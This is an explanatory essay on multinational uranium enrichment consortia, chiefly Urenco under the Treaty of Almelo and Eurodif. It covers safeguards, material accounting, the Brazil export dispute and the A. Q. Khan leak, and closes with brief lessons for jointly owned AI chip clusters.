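# Multinational uranium enrichment consortia, their safeguards, and lessons for jointly owned AI clusters

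## Enrichment plants, safeguards and the roles at a shared plant

A multinational enrichment consortium is a company, or a group of companies, through which several states share a plant that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. The two best-known consortia, Urenco and Eurodif, are European. Urenco's British, Dutch and German partners shared control and technology, while Eurodif's foreign shareholders invested in a plant that France ran with French technology. Since a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, the partners have to settle who reports on the plant and who inspects it.

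Owners of AI clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips with their buildings and power supply, now face a similar question. A foreign firm and a partner in the host state may own a cluster together, buy its chips from a company in a third country, and rent the capacity to a tenant who decides what to run. The same chips can be used for purposes the governments involved accept and for purposes they do not, and shared ownership alone does not determine who must declare the use or who may check it.

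### One process, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel at 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary sets the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%. Plants make both with the same process, dividing a feed of uranium hexafluoride gas into a product richer in uranium-235 and a remainder, the tails, that is poorer in it.

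Operators state the capacity of a plant in separative work units (SWU), and Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the unit as the standard measure of the effort that separating the isotopes takes. It is a measure neither of energy nor of the weight of the product. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function behind it, which assigns a value to uranium at any concentration x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

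The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, each multiplied by its mass in kilograms:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

P, T and F stand for product, tails and feed. A World Nuclear University lecture (2025) gives yearly figures for one large reactor: 140 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711% become 20 tonnes of product at 3.75% and 120 tonnes of tails at 0.2%. The function's values are 4.87 for the feed, 3.00 for the product and 6.19 for the tails. The sum is roughly 121,000 SWU, which the lecture rounds to 120,000.

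The same arithmetic shows why governments worry about fuel plants. At these tails, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural feed takes about 227 SWU, and roughly two thirds of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.75%. This is because most of the uranium-238 is removed early, which quickly shrinks the mass left to process. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of reactor fuel but only 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material, according to the World Nuclear Association.

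*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that 5,000 SWU a year is enough to produce 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. A plant sized for a single power reactor has about 24 times that capacity.

### Diffusion plants and centrifuge plants

Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges are the two enrichment processes that have worked on a commercial scale. In diffusion, compressors force the gas through porous membranes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, and the plant repeats this step some 1,400 times to reach reactor grade. Centrifuges spin the gas instead. Diffusion uses about 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, around fifty times the 40 to 50 that centrifuges use.

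Eurodif's diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France, Georges Besse I, could deliver 10.8 million SWU a year. It used most of the output of a neighbouring power station with four reactors. Its power draw at full production works out at nearly 3,000 megawatts around the clock, compared with about 60 megawatts for a centrifuge plant of the same capacity.

A centrifuge plant can be hidden in a way that a diffusion plant like Georges Besse I could not. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts a centrifuge plant's typical power use at 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a food-services building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Infrared imaging cannot pick out such a building, and so little gas escapes from it that air sampling fails beyond a few kilometres. Miller's 5,000-SWU plant would need about 500 square metres of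 floor space and less than 100 kilowatts of power.

Centrifuge plants also respond faster than diffusion plants. According to Miller, a diffusion plant needs months to settle after a change of product, while a centrifuge plant needs hours. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant built to make fuel could begin producing weapons material within days. The Georges Besse I diffusion plant closed in 2012 and the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013. Every enrichment plant now operating uses centrifuges.

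Kemp, one of the three, later argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that institutions focused on technology will be inadequate if states can build centrifuge plants secretly and without foreign help. In that case, he wrote, policy may have to turn back to states' motives. The possibility of secret plants limits what any consortium can achieve, because partners and inspectors can watch the shared plant but learn little there about a second plant that one partner builds elsewhere.

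### The duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The legal duty to accept inspectors comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others are non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the UN disarmament office). The safeguards serve only to verify that the state keeps its promises under the treaty and does not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to explosives.

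The duty covers all relevant nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether these take place in its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere". A state meets it by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, alone or together with other states. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material.

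Nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty to accept safeguards at home. They may sign a voluntary offer agreement, which lists civil plants the IAEA can choose to inspect.

Ownership is not one of the three tests. On the plain wording, a state whose electricity company owns a tenth of a foreign plant, with no say in running it, has no duty to place the uranium there under safeguards. A state that controls the activity has that duty even if the plant is abroad. Where several states control a plant jointly, Article III has no rule for dividing the safeguards work among them. If the host is a nuclear-weapon state and the foreign partners are passive shareholders, possibly no state has an Article III duty to open the plant to inspectors.

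### What inspectors look for

Inspectors at an enrichment plant try to detect diverted material, undeclared production, and enrichment above the declared level, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019).

Diversion means removing natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium from the declared flow. The main defence is material accounting. The operator records every cylinder that arrives or leaves, and inspectors weigh and sample a random selection.

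Undeclared production is harder to detect through material accounting. If an operator feeds in unrecorded uranium and withdraws unrecorded product at ordinary reactor grade, the books still balance. Inspectors therefore need other evidence, such as a check of the pipework against the declared design or access to the cascade halls where the centrifuges run. They can also compare declared output with the plant's capacity. In 2005 Miller argued that the IAEA could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity, so an operator could understate it and use the difference for undeclared production. The IAEA's 2019 guidance describes a separative work balance, but only for some plants, and the calculation relies on their design capacity.

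The most dangerous misuse is enriching uranium above the declared level, especially to make highly enriched uranium. It also tends to leave physical evidence, because particles escape and settle on surfaces. Inspectors have taken environmental samples inside cascade halls since 1996. Miller doubted the checks on excess production but judged this sampling a significant deterrent.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium enriched below 20%. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors should detect the loss of 75 kg in the lower-enriched forms within a year, and the production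 and diversion of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium within a month.

Both the amounts and the deadlines are open to dispute. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group Cochran worked for, had argued for cutting the figure for highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Cochran also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy to stop a state that already had the material. The significant quantity is best read as a planning figure for inspections, not as a physical threshold below which a weapon is impossible.

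### A small material balance

Accounting needs a boundary. A material balance area is an area, inside or outside a plant, for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material crosses the boundary in each transfer and how much is present when a stocktaking falls due. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between what the books show and what the stocktaking finds:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

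Suppose the plant that serves one reactor holds 40 kg of uranium-235 at the start of the year. Over the year, 995 kg enters in natural uranium, 750 kg leaves in the product and 240 kg leaves in the tails. The books should then show 40 + 995 − 750 − 240 = 45 kg. If the operator measures 42 kg at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 45 − 42 = 3 kg.

Some discrepancy is normal wherever a plant handles material in loose form, because every measurement has an error and some uranium clings to the equipment. Three missing kilograms therefore don't prove theft. The IAEA's benchmark for enrichment plants is a standard deviation of 0.2%, or about 2 kg on this throughput. Durst and colleagues explain that if the discrepancy approaches 75 kg, the agency may re-verify cylinders and look for uranium held up in the plant. If it persists at or above that level, the agency may declare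 an anomaly and report it to its Board of Governors.

This test is weaker at larger plants. Georges Besse II, the centrifuge plant that replaced the old one at Tricastin, reached a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, enough for about 62 such reactors. About 62 tonnes of uranium-235 would pass through it each year, and 0.2% of that is about 124 kg, well over a significant quantity. The 0.2% benchmark dates from the 1970s, and operators now weigh cylinders to within about 0.01%, so a well-run plant may do better. Even so, a yearly balance at a very large plant could fail to reveal a loss that would be clear at a small one, which is one reason to inspect more than once a year.

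### Six roles

One government may own a purely national plant, run it, control its technology and report on it. A consortium can split these roles among several parties.

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Owner | The states or firms that hold the shares |
| Operator | The body that runs the plant from day to day |
| Technology holder | The state or firm that controls the design of the essential equipment |
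| Host state | The state on whose territory the plant stands |
| Reporter | The authority that sends declarations and accounts to the inspectors |
| Inspector | The body that checks those declarations at the plant |

The operator supplies much of the information. Its staff weigh the cylinders, take inventory and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF). A state or regional authority passes the accounts to the IAEA, which verifies them independently. In the European Union that authority is Euratom, which also sends its own inspectors.

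An owner can have a share in the plant without having any of the other roles. Eurodif's foreign owners were entitled to some of the product, as the World Nuclear Association notes, but had no access to the technology. The host government regulates the operator of Urenco's plant in the United States but does not manage the plant.

An inspector wants to see the equipment to rule out misuse, but the technology holder wants as few people as possible to see it, because a leaked design could help another state build its own plant. Durst and colleagues describe one compromise, in which sensitive drawings stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly.

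No shareholders' agreement removes the host state's power to take over the plant. Safeguards would not physically stop a takeover. Wood and colleagues explain that safeguards exist to detect misuse early enough for other governments to respond, and that centrifuges may leave very little time to do so.

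## Urenco: joint control by three states under the Treaty of Almelo

On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge and enrich uranium together. It entered into force on 19 July 1971, and Urenco grew out of it. Each country hosts a plant and shares in the technology. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and German utilities own the remaining third. The governments therefore needed a way to make decisions that affected one another's security as well as the company's profits.

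### Why three governments pooled their work

Bannink notes in *URENCO 1970‒2020* that enrichment was mainly an American and Soviet monopoly until 1970. Western European utilities depended on the United States. Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte, in *URENCO's Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, a 2014 report for two anti-nuclear campaign groups, trace this dependence to the mid-1950s, when the United States responded to a French proposal for a European enrichment project by offering subsidised enrichment from its own diffusion plants. They say the offer delayed European collaboration by about 15 years.

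The governments gave their reasons in the preamble to the treaty, which Britain published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). They expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted Europe to have enough enrichment capacity to fuel the new power stations. Each had already made progress with the centrifuge. They also hoped joint work would help integrate the European economy, although Britain was still outside the European Communities.

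Scale was probably another reason for the three states to work together. The three American diffusion plants had a combined capacity of 17 million SWU a year. The treaty has special financial rules for building the partners' first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, about 2% of the American figure and enough for three large reactors at most. Separate national programmes would each have been smaller still.

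American supply became less dependable after the treaty was signed in 1970. The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974 and took none for four years. This came too late to explain the treaty, but it gave the partners a reason to continue and customers a reason to consider buying from them.

Britain was the only one of the three partners with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force the day after the signing at Almelo, but West Germany and the Netherlands did not ratify it until 1975. In the meantime, the Treaty of Almelo gave each partner a direct promise from the other two about how they would use the centrifuge.

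### The Joint Committee

Article I gives each government, or a company it nominates, the right to take part in the joint enterprises "on a basis of equality of interest". Each partner is entitled to an equal share but may take less. The governments also agreed to promote an integrated research programme, so the sharing extended to centrifuge designs.

Article II puts a Joint Committee above the companies. Each government sends one representative with one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. In December 1979, the British energy minister Norman Lamont told the House of Commons that the committee normally met about four times a year (Hansard, 1979).

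| Matter | The committee's power under Article II |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Decides any question about them |
| Secrecy | Decides questions about classification and security procedures |
| Exports | Decides on proposals to send information, equipment or material outside the three countries, or to license its use there |
| Ownership | Approves the companies' founding documents and composition, and any change to them |
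| Siting | Approves the location of major installations |
| Research | Approves programmes that the governments fund jointly |
| New partner states | Advises the governments on terms |

The committee can issue directives on these matters, and the companies must carry them out. A government can therefore stop an export by voting no in the committee, even if it lacks a majority on a company's board.

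Unanimity works much better for stopping something than for making a partner act. An export does not go ahead if the committee cannot agree on it, but lax security at one partner's site continues if the committee cannot agree on how to correct it. The dispute over Brazil concerned an export, while the one over A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, concerned lax security.

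Article VIII sets out a procedure for resolving some deadlocks. A dispute goes first to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and then, if one of them asks, to an arbitral commission of three. Each side appoints one member and those two choose the chairman. If an appointment is late, the President of the European Court of Human Rights can make it. The commission decides by majority and nobody can appeal.

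However, a partner can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds, and the procedure covers only disputes about how to interpret or apply the treaty and the committee's decisions. A partner that votes against an export simply because it thinks the sale unwise is using its vote as the treaty intends, which seems to leave an arbitrator nothing to interpret.

### What the partners gave up, and for how long

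Under Article III, no partner may engage in commercial centrifuge enrichment, or help anyone else do so, except through the partnership. A partner that wants to start a new research programme with a commercial aim must first offer it to the joint companies and wait four months. If they decline and the partner goes ahead alone, it must offer the companies the results and wait another four months before using them.

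In exchange, each partner gets some assurance of supply. The companies must try to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if this means building new capacity. They must fill the order if the customer's country provides whatever extra finance the companies and the other partners will not.

Article III concerns only commerce. The commitments on weapons are in Article VI, where the partners undertake that nothing at their disposal through the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The wording expressly includes states bound by the treaty itself, which means West Germany and the Netherlands. The partners also undertake that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

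The treaty restricts Britain less. Britain exploded its first device before 1967, so the first undertaking does not protect against a British weapons programme. The second keeps the joint plants out of such a programme, and Article IV limits what Britain may do with information its partners have transferred. But no article forbids a separate British military plant that uses only British work.

For verification, Article VII relies on Euratom's safeguards in West Germany and the Netherlands, Britain's own accounting measures, and any obligations the partners have to the IAEA. It also provides for consultations and exchanges of visits so the partners can satisfy themselves that each other's procedures work. These visits concern the safeguards on nuclear material and do not give partners a general right to inspect how the others protect secrets or vet staff.

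Under Article XV, once the treaty had been in force for ten years, a partner could leave by giving one year's notice. The earliest notice could therefore come in July 1981, and the earliest departure in July 1982. Article XVI allows all three partners to end the treaty together at any time.

Article XVII requires the partners to make arrangements, after a state leaves, to continue the peaceful-use undertakings, the safeguards and the protection of secrets. Until they do, Articles V, VI and VII remain in force, so a departing state cannot escape these duties by refusing to negotiate. Article III is not included, so a state that left could presumably go into commercial enrichment by itself, still bound by the promises about peaceful use.

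A state that withdrew would also keep the plant on its soil and the engineers who knew how to run it. Article XVII preserves a legal duty, which gives the remaining partners grounds for complaint but no physical control over the machines.

### From national partners to one company

The treaty refers to "joint industrial enterprises" in the plural, and in the 1970s each country had its own industrial partner: British Nuclear Fuels in Britain, Uranit in West Germany and Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) in the Netherlands. Urenco made its first commercial delivery from pilot plants in September 1975. Larger plants opened in 1977 at Almelo and at Capenhurst in north-west England, where Britain had enriched uranium for weapons by diffusion. A plant at Gronau, in West Germany, began production in August 1985.

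Urenco's enrichment capacity was small at first. In a written answer in February 1980, Lamont put the total at about 460,000 SWU a year (Hansard, 1980). That would have served fewer than four large reactors.

The Dutch government intended industry to take over UCN in the long run. At first, Philips, Shell and the chemicals company DSM each held 10%, two engineering companies each held 7.5%, and the state held the remaining 55%. When UCN had to expand, largely to serve a contested contract with Brazil, the companies declined to invest more. According to Bannink and colleagues, the state then invested the equivalent of €214 million, and its share rose to 98.9% in 1980. It bought the last 1.1% in 2009 for €17 million.

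The British government owns a third of Urenco through Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government owns a third through UCN. The German utilities E.ON and RWE own the remaining third through Uranit, in which they have equal stakes. The German government owns no shares but has the same vote on the Joint Committee as the British and Dutch governments.

The group now runs the plants. The company that operates the Gronau plant has a single shareholder, Urenco Enrichment Company Ltd in London, according to Urenco Deutschland's management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*. The group also pools profits. Bannink and colleagues found that UCN's published results were a third of the group's, apart from UCN's own holding costs, and did not depend on how the Almelo plant performed. A partner therefore earns the same from a centrifuge at home as from one abroad, which removes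 one reason to favour its own plant.

Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) has the exclusive task of developing and making the centrifuges. Urenco owns 50% of ETC, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*, and shares ownership with the French enrichment industry. The company that holds the technology is therefore now separate from the one that operates the plants, and it involves one more country than the Treaty of Almelo did.

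Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* gives a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year across four plants: Almelo, Capenhurst, Gronau and Eunice in New Mexico. That is roughly 37 times the 1980 figure. Bannink and colleagues estimate that a typical large reactor needs 140,000 SWU a year, so Urenco could supply about 120 of them. The company had more than 50 customers in over 20 countries and orders worth €21.3 billion.

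Urenco is adding about 2.5 million SWU of capacity. Almelo will grow from 5.1 million to about 6.6 million once its second new production line is running in 2030, and Eunice, in the United States, is adding 700,000 to the 4.9 million it had in 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). The remaining 300,000 or so is for Gronau. More than a quarter of Urenco's capacity is in the United States, which is not a party to the Treaty of Almelo.

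Urenco is also moving to higher enrichment. At the end of 2025 the American plant began producing uranium enriched to up to 10%, and the company plans to offer up to 19.75% from Capenhurst starting in 2031. That is just below the 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium and is consistent with Article VI, which prohibits producing weapons-grade uranium for weapons. But uranium at that level has already undergone most of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, so the partners have more to lose if any of it goes missing.

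#### The attempt to sell

In April 2013 the British government announced that it wanted to sell its one-third stake in Urenco. The two German utilities were also looking into a sale, and in May the Dutch government said it intended to sell its whole stake. According to Bannink and colleagues, the main Dutch argument was that the shareholding did not give the state enough control to protect the public interest.

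In February 2014, Socialist and Christian Democrat members of the Dutch parliament instead asked the government to reconsider acquiring 51% of Urenco, but a majority voted against them. The cabinet had already rejected the idea because of its cost. The Dutch state kept its shares. A motion from *Nucleaire veiligheid*, a 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), describes the finance minister as holding a third of Urenco through UCN.

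The argument about control makes sense only for what shareholders decide, such as investment and dividends. The Netherlands holds its veto over exports and secrecy as a party to the treaty, and would have kept it after selling every share. The Joint Committee must also agree unanimously to a change in the composition of the companies. On that wording, any of the three governments could have stopped a sale to a buyer it distrusted.

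### The Brazil contract

In the late 1970s the partners disagreed over a contract with Nuclebras, Brazil's state nuclear company. Urenco was to supply fuel for two reactors, Angra II and III, from 1981. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had no duty under it to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

The Dutch were mainly concerned about plutonium. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in weapons once a reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. Safeguards on the fuel Urenco shipped would have limited value if Brazil could later stockpile plutonium from it under its own control.

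The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret briefing for senior American officials, reported on 7 February that the Dutch government had accepted weaker terms in December than it had hoped for. Brazil could store the plutonium under IAEA rules if the agency had adopted any by 1985, when the fuel would be due for reprocessing. If not, Brazil and the three partners would work out their own safeguards. The CIA attributed the Dutch concession partly to Brazil's hard line and partly to an American recommendation to supply another Brazilian reactor.

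The Dutch parliament rejected this arrangement. It approved the expansion of the Almelo plant but demanded that Brazil agree to firmer safeguards on plutonium storage by 1981, before Urenco delivered the fuel. It also wanted every new Urenco customer to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities. The demands came from the government's own supporters as well as the opposition.

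#### How much the veto was worth

On paper, the Dutch position was very strong. The Joint Committee had to approve exports of material produced under the collaboration, so the Netherlands could refuse consent for uranium from Capenhurst as well as from Almelo. Britain and West Germany could not avoid this by selling centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership, because Article III prohibited it. They also could not leave before July 1982, by which time deliveries were due to have begun. To supply Brazil without Dutch consent, they would have had to break the treaty or persuade the Dutch to help end it.

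The CIA nevertheless judged that the Dutch had little leverage. Its analysts expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil on their own if the Dutch kept resisting, even though this could destroy the consortium. Other suppliers were eager for Brazil's business, and British and West German officials complained that Dutch obstinacy was hurting Urenco's reputation as a supplier.

The partners had also put strong pressure on the Dutch to enlarge the Almelo plant, and could have claimed enormous damages if parliament had refused. Some West German businessmen were apparently disappointed that it agreed, because a refusal would have given them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau. The Dutch government argued that it had to satisfy its partners to keep any influence over their nuclear exports.

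This was an intelligence forecast, and Britain and West Germany never had to decide whether to act as it predicted. But it explains why the Dutch government did not behave like a state with an absolute veto, since it could have lost the partnership, and the veto with it, by using the veto once.

Britain saw no reason to use its own veto. When an MP asked in March 1978 whether he would veto the export, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that there was "no need for a veto" because the safeguards already negotiated were adequate (Hansard, 1978). In May another minister reported that discussions among the three governments and Brazil were continuing (Hansard, 1978). Benn said in June that deliveries would not start until an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle had finished, which left some time for the discussions (Hansard, 1978).

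The Dutch lower house narrowly accepted the supply to Brazil. The parties in favour held 81 of the 150 seats, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power.

#### How the dispute ended

The Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes in Brasilia on 1 September 1978 on the supply of enriched uranium to Brazil. The notes, published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, as *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978), place the uranium and all nuclear material later produced from it under a 1976 safeguards agreement among Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA. That agreement also rules out explosive use.

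The four governments agreed to work toward an IAEA regime for storing plutonium. If it seemed unlikely to exist in time, Brazil would store plutonium from Urenco fuel under ad hoc arrangements that all four governments accepted. These arrangements had to follow the principles of Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's statute, which allows the agency to require countries to deposit surplus material with it.

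In an added interpretative statement, the Dutch ambassador said that if there was no IAEA regime at least two years before Brazil was due to reprocess the fuel, the four governments would work together on a substitute, and that one regime or the other would be ready before reprocessing began. The ambassador said that Britain and West Germany shared this reading and that the Dutch "take it" Brazil did too, but Brazil's own note does not repeat it.

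The British minister Frank Judd described Brazil's earlier concessions in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. In January 1978 Brazil had agreed to store the plutonium under an IAEA regime or, failing that, under an ad hoc regime that followed the principles of Article XII.A.5 and that all four governments would have to approve. The September notes contain much the same terms. The main visible addition is the ambassador's timetable, which is only a promise to negotiate a storage system.

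Parliament's resistance therefore brought months of further talks and a clearer deadline, but not the firm storage agreement it had asked for. One of the September terms narrowed joint control. Brazil needed prior consent from West Germany, acting as a party to the Treaty of Almelo, to re-export the material, while the Netherlands would get copies of the notifications. Three days later the Dutch embassy in Bonn sent the West German government its own proposals about the exported material, as Overheid.nl's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978) records.

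The unanimity requirement at least revealed the disagreement before any uranium left Europe. Each government knew what the others proposed to sell and on what terms, and parliaments in two countries could question ministers about it. The Dutch government would have had much less bargaining power if it had been an ordinary minority shareholder.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

In 1972, a Dutch subcontractor to UCN hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. He worked there for about three years, including a short time at Almelo as a translator, and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan then built centrifuges from Urenco designs. In *Beyond the IR-1*, Voûte and Lincy (2021) trace one Pakistani model to a Dutch machine and another to a German one, and describe how Khan later passed designs and components to Iran. Bannink and colleagues say he also supplied Libya and North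 Korea.

Although Khan worked in the Netherlands, the technology lost included a German design. Pooling their research had given the three countries a better centrifuge programme, but it also meant that poor security in one country could expose another's work.

#### What the Dutch inquiry found

A working group of Dutch ministries investigated the Khan affair and reported in October 1979. Parliament debated an adapted version in 1980, and the government published the original only on 22 December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* describes parliament's version in its title as heavily censored.

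The working group's central finding was that it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed it to a foreign power, though it thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive information through him. Later accounts are much more definite. In the January 2006 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Affaire-Khan* (2006), one member called it a fact that Khan had taken secret centrifuge information to Pakistan.

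The problem involved equipment as well as information. The report to parliament also mentioned the export of 6,500 specially hardened tubes from the Netherlands, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. Khan had learned which firms could supply a country with little industry of its own, and this knowledge may have been as useful to Pakistan as the designs.

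#### Whose duty failed

After British ministers had received the Dutch report in confidence, Lamont told the House of Commons that the three governments had agreed common security principles and minimum standards, but that each was responsible for applying them in its own country. He said a citizen of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed.

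The Dutch authorities did not follow these rules in Khan's case. Nobody asked the Joint Committee to clear him or told it when he left for Pakistan. The treaty also required a report of the apparent breach, but the committee received it only long afterwards. When asked why Britain had not been informed, Lamont said his government had asked the Dutch the same question and received "no satisfactory explanation".

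Ray Whitney, a Conservative MP, defended the company by arguing that Khan had never worked for Urenco and that the Dutch authorities were to blame (Hansard (1979)). He was right about the employer, but this is a weak defence. A subcontractor's employee had access to the partnership's secrets, so a clearance rule that covered only Urenco's own staff would have done little to protect them.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, raised the alarm inside the Netherlands around 1976, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) by the SP, the Dutch Socialist Party. The SP wrote that he lost his job and that the government had intimidated him. It also asked why the secret services had let Khan go and what part the CIA had played, though these were an opposition party's questions rather than findings. The government has since examined whether its conduct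 harmed Veerman, drawing on material that included a 1986 ombudsman's report and a 2020 report by the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, according to *Overzicht documenten* from Officiële bekendmakingen.

#### What the partners could do

Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after allegations appeared in the press. The Dutch gave their interim findings at the Joint Committee's meeting that June, nearly four years after Khan left. The British and West German representatives insisted on a thorough investigation, and the three governments told Urenco to review its security.

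In September the committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle and that the governments needed to apply them properly. It agreed to improve some details and monitor more closely how each country applied the rules. The energy secretary, David Howell, told Parliament in October that the security authorities of the three countries would send the committee regular reports (Hansard 1979), and Lamont repeated this in December.

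Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, protested to her Dutch counterpart on 6 December, and he assured her that everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition. She rejected a suggestion for a joint British and West German inquiry. In January 1980 she was still relying on diplomatic channels and the Joint Committee, according to Hansard (1980).

These steps were slow, and all depended on Dutch cooperation. British investigators had no power to question a Dutch subcontractor. Withdrawal was not yet possible, and it would not have recovered the designs. Arbitration might have established that the Netherlands had broken the rules, but the Dutch could have blocked it on security grounds, and a ruling against them would have come years too late.

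Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who pursued the affair, argued that with earlier notice Britain would have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted certain electrical inverters, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also power centrifuges. Britain brought the relevant types under export control on 9 November 1978, about three years after Khan had left. Dalyell could not prove that an earlier warning would have stopped the purchases, but it would at least have given British officials something to look for.

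#### The case in court

Dutch prosecutors charged Khan with attempting to obtain secret information, a narrower accusation than stealing the designs. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served the summons on him in Pakistan, and there was no second trial.

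The criminal file later disappeared. *Documenten verkregen via de Wet Openbaarheid Bestuur (WOB)*, a page by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, lists a November 2005 report by the Dutch state archives inspectorate on the file's loss from the Amsterdam courts. Khan never served a sentence in the Netherlands, and the appeal was decided on procedural grounds, so it did not clear him on the facts.

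### Do partners deter one another?

The case for shared ownership as a safeguard is that partners watch one another. A government that wanted to misuse a joint plant would have to hide the misuse from foreign colleagues, officials and shareholders, and would lose their cooperation if they found out. Urenco (2017) has gone further and called the controls around the company, including Euratom and IAEA inspections, a model for non-proliferation.

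Neither episode directly tests this. The Brazilian case concerned feared misuse by a customer, and Khan was an individual who stole from the partnership. Nobody had accused a partner government of diverting uranium or enriching it for weapons. If no partner ever tried, it is hard to say how much credit belongs to the other partners, how much to the inspectors, and how much to Britain already having its own weapons and the other two not seeking any.

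Deterrence requires that partners can find out about misuse and respond to it, and the episodes provide evidence about both. Over Brazil, the partners had full information because an export needed their approval. Their response was weak because all three would share the profit from the sale, and two of them cared more about that profit than about the remaining risk. Having partners monitor each other gives little protection against something most of them want to do.

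In Khan's case, the Dutch authorities broke the reporting rules for years, and the other two governments did not learn enough to ask questions until the story reached the newspapers. A supporter of the deterrence argument could fairly reply that a leak of documents is much easier to conceal than a change in what a plant produces. Copying drawings leaves the originals in place, while diverting uranium creates a discrepancy in the material accounts, and high enrichment tends to leave particles for inspectors to find.

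But the reply relies mostly on the inspectors rather than the partners. The partnership itself added the Joint Committee, which could act only on what governments brought to it. The 1979 reforms did not remove this weakness, because they required more frequent security reports but still left each country's own authorities to write them.

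## Eurodif: foreign shareholders in a plant run by France

Eurodif's foreign partners could buy part of the plant's output and collect dividends in return for their money, but France kept control. They had no vote like the one the Urenco governments gave one another at Almelo. Belgium and Spain kept their shares on these terms for more than thirty years. Iran joined in the mid-1970s, fell out with France after its revolution, and never received any uranium.

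### The founding agreement

The project grew out of French weapons work. In the 1960s the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) had four diffusion plants in series at Pierrelatte, next to Tricastin, the last of which could enrich uranium to more than 90%. From 1969, France wanted to build on this experience and become independent in civil fuel as well, according to the French technical note *Fiche ACD 05 Enrichissement uranium*.

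At the end of that year President Georges Pompidou invited other European countries to study a large joint plant. In February 1972 France, Belgium, Italy and the three countries that had already signed the Treaty of Almelo (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany) formed an association to carry out the study. Spain and Sweden joined later. Britain and the Netherlands pulled out in 1973, and West Germany did not sign the agreement that turned the association into a company.

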